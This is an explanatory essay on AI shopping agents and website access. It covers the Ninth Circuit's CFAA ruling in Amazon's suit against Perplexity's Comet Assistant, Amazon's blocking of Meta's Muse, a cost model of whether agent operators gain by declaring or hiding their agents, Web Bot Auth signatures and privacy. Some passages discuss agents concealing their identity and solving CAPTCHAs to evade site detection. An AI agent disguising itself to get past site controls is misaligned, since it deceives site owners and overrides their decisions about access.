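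Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains how the appeals court decided who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The law applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the Assistant is a tool. When a user asks it to shop, it takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Those servers do not communicate with Amazon's. The court therefore held that the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

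According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that the Assistant does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. The court did not choose between these comparisons. It found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

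On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, leaving the August ruling in place. That ruling concerns only the two hacking laws and a preliminary order, so it does not establish a general right to send an agent anywhere. Amazon can still argue that Perplexity broke its terms of service. A court might also rule differently on an agent with more independence, or one whose operator's servers contact the site directly.

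Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon says evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what the company told the judges. The August ruling depended on how Comet communicates, so proof that the court had the technical facts wrong could change the outcome.

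The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. An Amazon spokesperson said that such applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon also complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it had said that the agent cannot see passwords or payment details, which are kept in secure storage.

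In its comparison with delivery apps, Amazon demands that Muse identify itself and also claims the right to refuse Muse once it has. Identification would let Amazon see which orders came from Muse and trace problems to Meta, and it is hard to object to when an agent is spending money in somebody's account. But agents have a reason not to identify themselves if Amazon can then refuse them.

### Whether it pays to declare

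An operator will sign its agent's requests only if the agent does at least as well as it would by hiding:

share of declared visits that succeed × value of a task ≥ share of hidden visits that succeed × value of a task − cost of hiding

Suppose an operator earns 50 cents for each purchase its agent completes. A hidden agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and needs one solved CAPTCHA per attempt, which costs 0.2 cents. Hiding therefore earns an average of 44.8 cents per attempt, so declaring the agent earns more only if more than 89.6% of declared visits succeed. The table shows how this threshold changes if sites get better at catching hidden agents, or if the risk of lawsuits and lost customers from hiding costs the operator 10 cents per attempt.

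| Situation | Hidden visits that succeed | Cost of hiding | Declared visits that must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A CAPTCHA only | 90% | 0.2 cents | 89.6% |
| Better detection | 45% | 0.2 cents | 44.6% |
| Legal and commercial risk | 90% | 10.2 cents | 69.6% |

The CAPTCHA hardly affects whether an agent declares itself. A site that wants agents to declare themselves has to admit most of those that do, and it also helps to make hiding risky or unreliable. If Amazon blocks every agent it recognises, no declared visit succeeds there, so declaring isn't worthwhile as long as Amazon's detection misses some undeclared agents. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

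hCaptcha argues that legitimate agents should clearly identify themselves and that some agent companies now evade detection in the same ways as criminals. It also says it has detected fraud campaigns that were probably using Comet. hCaptcha sells tools for detecting and controlling agents, so it benefits if sites see them as a threat. But its advice to customers fits the calculation, because it leaves each site free to admit, restrict or block the agents it recognises.

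An agent's incentive to sign also depends on where it runs. Sites already suspect an agent in a data centre because it shares its addresses with many others, so signing can only help it. An agent like Comet's works inside the user's own browser, on the user's home connection, and already looks like a returning customer. It gains little by signing, and the August ruling gives it the stronger legal protection. Unless sites reward signing, the agents that are hardest to detect are therefore likely to be the last to sign.

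Sites differ in how much they gain by admitting agents. A shop with unsold stock loses a sale when it turns one away, but a ticket seller whose concert will sell out anyway does not. Agents that order the instant ticket sales open would also beat fans who click by hand. The seller could remove that advantage by drawing lots among everyone who registers. But a broker with 49 accounts would then have 49 chances, so the seller would still have to find out which accounts belong to the same person.

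### Who decides which agents get in

Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use criminal statutes to block competing technology that users had chosen to install, according to PPC Land (2026). The digital rights group EFF, Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI were among those supporting Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the civil liberties group ACLU also urged the court to reject Amazon's interpretation. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade association for publishers, backed Amazon.

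Perplexity also argued that Amazon's real concern was that agents would show shoppers less advertising, according to FindLaw. Amazon denied this and said it feared a worse shopping experience. Amazon could have had both concerns, and a site's owner does not have to explain why it blocks an agent. A site that sells its own products or assistant can block a rival agent the same way it blocks a dangerous one.

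Critics fear that a few companies will end up deciding which agents sites admit. Web Bot Auth does not require this, since anyone can publish a key and any site can check a signature. But the draft gives sites no way to tell each other how an agent has behaved, so a small shop that receives a request from an unknown agent will probably rely on its security provider's list, as a small forum would for device attestation.

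Cloudflare already keeps a list of recognized agents and bots. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a form that operators use to apply for recognition as a "signed agent" or a "verified bot". Each site can set its own rules, but Cloudflare sits in front of so many websites that a refusal could shut an agent out of a large part of the web. Critics of the browser makers' plan for anonymous tokens raised the same problem for archive crawlers.

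A companion draft would give sites more information for judging an operator. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), two of whom work at Cloudflare and one at Amazon, describe a public card on which an operator states its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. The card could help a small operator introduce itself, but it contains only the operator's own claims, so somebody still has to decide whether to believe them.

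### What a signature reveals about the user

If millions of customers share a company's key, a site can tell from a signed request which company's agent is visiting but not which customer sent it. This protects the customer's privacy on sites that don't require a login, but it also prevents the site from identifying which customer misbehaved. If a ticket broker uses the same assistant as ordinary fans, a ticket seller may have to limit or block all of them.

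Giving each customer a separate key would solve that problem but make the customer traceable across sites, as a phone's attestation key does. Meunier and Major warn against this and recommend keys that identify a company or a role. They also suggest changing keys regularly, but this does little to protect the privacy of someone who runs an agent from a personal website, because sites recognise the address where the agent publishes its keys, which stays the same when the key changes.

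On a site where the customer is already logged in, such as Amazon, a signature reveals little more than which agent they use. The agent's operator may learn much more. When Comet's Assistant shops, Perplexity's servers receive screenshots of the pages it is using, which can include whatever the shop shows a logged-in customer. A mandate adds a signed record of what the customer wanted and how much they were willing to pay. A seller that can read the customer's spending limit has a reason to charge the full amount.

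An anonymous credential could let an agent use its owner's good standing without revealing the owner's name, and the browser makers' July 2026 plan works roughly this way. Meunier helped to write both that plan and Web Bot Auth, but Web Bot Auth leaves out anonymous authentication. If an operator wants sites to recognise its agent and the customer using it wants to stay anonymous, the two systems would need to work together.
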